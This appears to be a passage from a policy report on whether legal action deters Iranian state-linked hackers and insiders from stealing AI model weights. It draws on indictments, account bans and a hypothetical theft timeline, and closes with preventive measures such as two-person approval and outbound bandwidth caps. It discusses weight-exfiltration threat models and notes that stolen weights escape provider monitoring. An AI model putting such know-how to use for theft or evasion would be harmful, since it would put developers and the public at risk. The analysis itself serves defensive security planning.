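An AI company could use the same method to take over web addresses that host fake copies of its employees' login page. This would be most useful before the hackers reached the model's weights. If they had already copied the weights to a server in Iran, taking over the address would achieve very little.

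### People whom US courts can reach

Deterrence is much more plausible when the thief lives in the United States, because the FBI can make an arrest without waiting for the suspect to leave Iran. On 19 February 2026 it arrested three engineers in San Jose, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. A grand jury had charged them the day before with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies.

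The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) alleges that Samaneh Ghandali uploaded more than 300 Google files to a foreign messaging app between August 2021 and July 2023. Some of the files described the security features of the processors in Google's Pixel phones. Google noticed in July 2023, cut off her access and interviewed her. She signed a statement saying that she had not shared the files with anyone.

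On the same day, someone used a laptop that she and Khosravi shared to search for ways to delete messages and for how long a phone company kept them "to print out for court". A few days later, prosecutors say, someone began using her phone to photograph Khosravi's work screens, which showed his employer's secrets. Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* identifies the employer as Qualcomm, another chip company. Security software that watches for file transfers can't detect someone photographing a screen. That December, she allegedly took about 24 more pictures the night before the couple flew to Iran, and someone opened many of them on her laptop there.

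If the allegations are true, the couple were clearly worried about a court case, but they responded by changing their methods and carrying on. The investigation didn't immediately keep them away from secrets either. Samaneh Ghandali started a new job as a security researcher at another chip company two months after the FBI searched their home in March 2024. Khosravi kept his job until August 2025.

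The files were mostly about phone chips, and the case was not an Iranian theft of AI weights. Prosecutors charged the three with trade-secret theft and obstruction, not economic espionage, and did not allege that Iran's government asked for the files or received them. Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, and a judge released all three on bond.

Still, the case shows why an employee has more to fear than a hacker in Tehran. An engineer in San Jose can't avoid arrest by staying at home, and he has a salary, a career and perhaps a visa to lose. The sentence is less predictable. Ding got just under a year, while Williams got more than seven for selling the hacking tools.

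The threat of prison may not deter an employee who is being coerced. Iranian intelligence could threaten an engineer's parents in Iran, for example, and he might then regard a US prison sentence as the lesser danger. A company can make such coercion less likely to succeed by giving staff a safe way to report threats and by not letting anyone copy the model weights alone.

Companies that supply the thieves also have something to lose. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 15 of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips just to load one copy. US export rules bar selling them to Iran, so a contractor would have to buy smuggled chips or rent computers abroad. A hosting company in Europe or the Gulf with American customers would have good reason to refuse if it knew what it was hosting, and a chip reseller faces similar risks. But two smuggled servers with eight chips each could run the model for a small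 team of hackers, so pressure on suppliers is more likely to prevent large-scale use than all use.

### What AI companies do themselves

AI companies can close an account without a court order. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to the CyberAv3ngers, the IRGC persona, after they used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and its default passwords. OpenAI judged that they had learned little they couldn't have found with ordinary tools. In January 2025 Google reported that, among the state hackers it tracked, Iranian groups used its Gemini chatbot the most. They used it to research defence organisations, look for security flaws and write phishing material.

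OpenAI's October 2026 report covered propaganda, not hacking. According to The Record, OpenAI had banned the accounts of an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists. Outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

Banning an account is quick but has modest effects, because the user can open another or switch to a freely downloadable model. It didn't stop the CyberAv3ngers, whom France blames for sabotaging supermarket refrigerators two years after OpenAI's first report. The published reports may be more useful than the bans, since other companies can check their own systems for the methods described.

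These reports depend on hackers using the companies' own servers. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its AI for a largely automated attack on technology companies and government agencies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not have seen this if the hackers had stolen the weights and run the model on their own servers, which is one reason why theft would be worse than misuse.

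AI companies must also keep sanctioned people off their services. The leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in Iran, but the banned accounts show that Iranians get around this, probably by using foreign internet connections and false details. Good customer checks help protect a company from OFAC's fines but are unlikely to keep out a state hacking team for long.

The same rules could make it illegal to pay hackers who threaten to publish the weights. Paying would also be a bad bargain, because the company could never check that they had deleted every copy.

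### A hypothetical theft

Suppose hackers at an Iranian contractor copy an American company's best model on 28 February 2027. The company notices the next morning, which is unusually fast. It calls the FBI that day and saves all its logs. The table shows what might happen next if each step took as long as it did in a real case.

| Step | Delay in the real case | Date in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
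| A court gives the company control of the hackers' web addresses | Weeks (Microsoft, 2019) | March 2027 |
| The FBI searches a suspect's home or a server | 8 months after detection (Google engineers) | November 2027 |
| Prosecutors publish charges | Nearly 31 months after detection (Google engineers) | September 2029 |
| The State Department sanctions a foreign company that used the model | 31 months after the first charges (Ding) | Spring 2032 |
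| Police arrest one of the hackers on holiday | About 8½ years after the last alleged phishing (Amir Barati) | August 2035 |

The government can act faster. Prosecutors charged a suspect in the HBO hack within about six months of the first alleged break-in, and the Treasury sanctioned six IRGC officials less than three months after the Unitronics attacks. At those speeds, sanctions in the example would come by late May 2027 and charges by the end of August. But by then the contractor would have had the model for months and could have given copies to several Iranian agencies.

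The process could also take much longer. The company in the example noticed within a day, while Google took about 23 months to notice Samaneh Ghandali's alleged uploads. With that delay, prosecutors wouldn't publish the charges until 2031.

Developers replace their leading models often, so this one would probably be obsolete by September 2029. That would reduce any further harm, but the thieves would have been able to use the model for its whole commercial life before anyone charged them. The contractor might also have changed its name by then.

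### The case that legal pressure works

Some researchers think the law prevents more attacks than this example suggests. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that hackers leave many badly protected companies alone partly because the threat of prosecution probably deters attacks that would otherwise be profitable. They note that police have repeatedly found and arrested people behind especially damaging attacks, and that intelligence agencies can often identify attackers from their habits, such as the malware they reuse.

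This is plausible for criminals, who can choose a legal job instead. Murphy and Stone mention two other reasons why there are fewer attacks than there could be, well-paid software work and a shortage of skilled hackers, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the law. The argument is weaker for a state hacker in Iran, whose employer protects him from arrest and may not let him leave.

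Iranian hackers are not known to have stolen an AI model's weights. Legal pressure could be one reason. Another could be that Iranian groups have often gone after easy targets, such as water plants that still used factory passwords, and a leading AI company should be much harder to get into. Years of charges against Iranians did not protect Stryker, a large American company.

AI may weaken the legal threat further. Murphy and Stone expect AI to do work that now requires skilled people, which would remove one limit on the number of attacks. If AI also writes the malware and runs the break-in, investigators may find fewer of the human habits that help them identify the attackers.

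### What a security plan can count on

A company can reasonably expect the FBI to help it understand a break-in, and a court to take away the attackers' web addresses within weeks. It can also expect the threat of prison to deter some employees and suppliers from stealing, provided they know the company keeps good logs and reports thefts. It should decide in advance who calls the FBI, which records to save and which lawyer will ask for a court order.

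An AI company can't plan on getting stolen weights back, collecting damages from Iran or seeing the hackers in court. It also shouldn't assume that fear of an indictment will stop a contractor who hacks for Iran from attacking it. It therefore has to rely mainly on prevention, and the most useful measures make copying the weights slow or impossible without help. A company can keep the weights on as few machines as possible and require two people to approve any transfer.

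The company can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. Suppose it caps all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second for a research model that the public doesn't yet use. Copying 2 terabytes would then take more than 18 days instead of four and a half hours, giving the security team a reasonable chance of noticing before most of the model has been copied.
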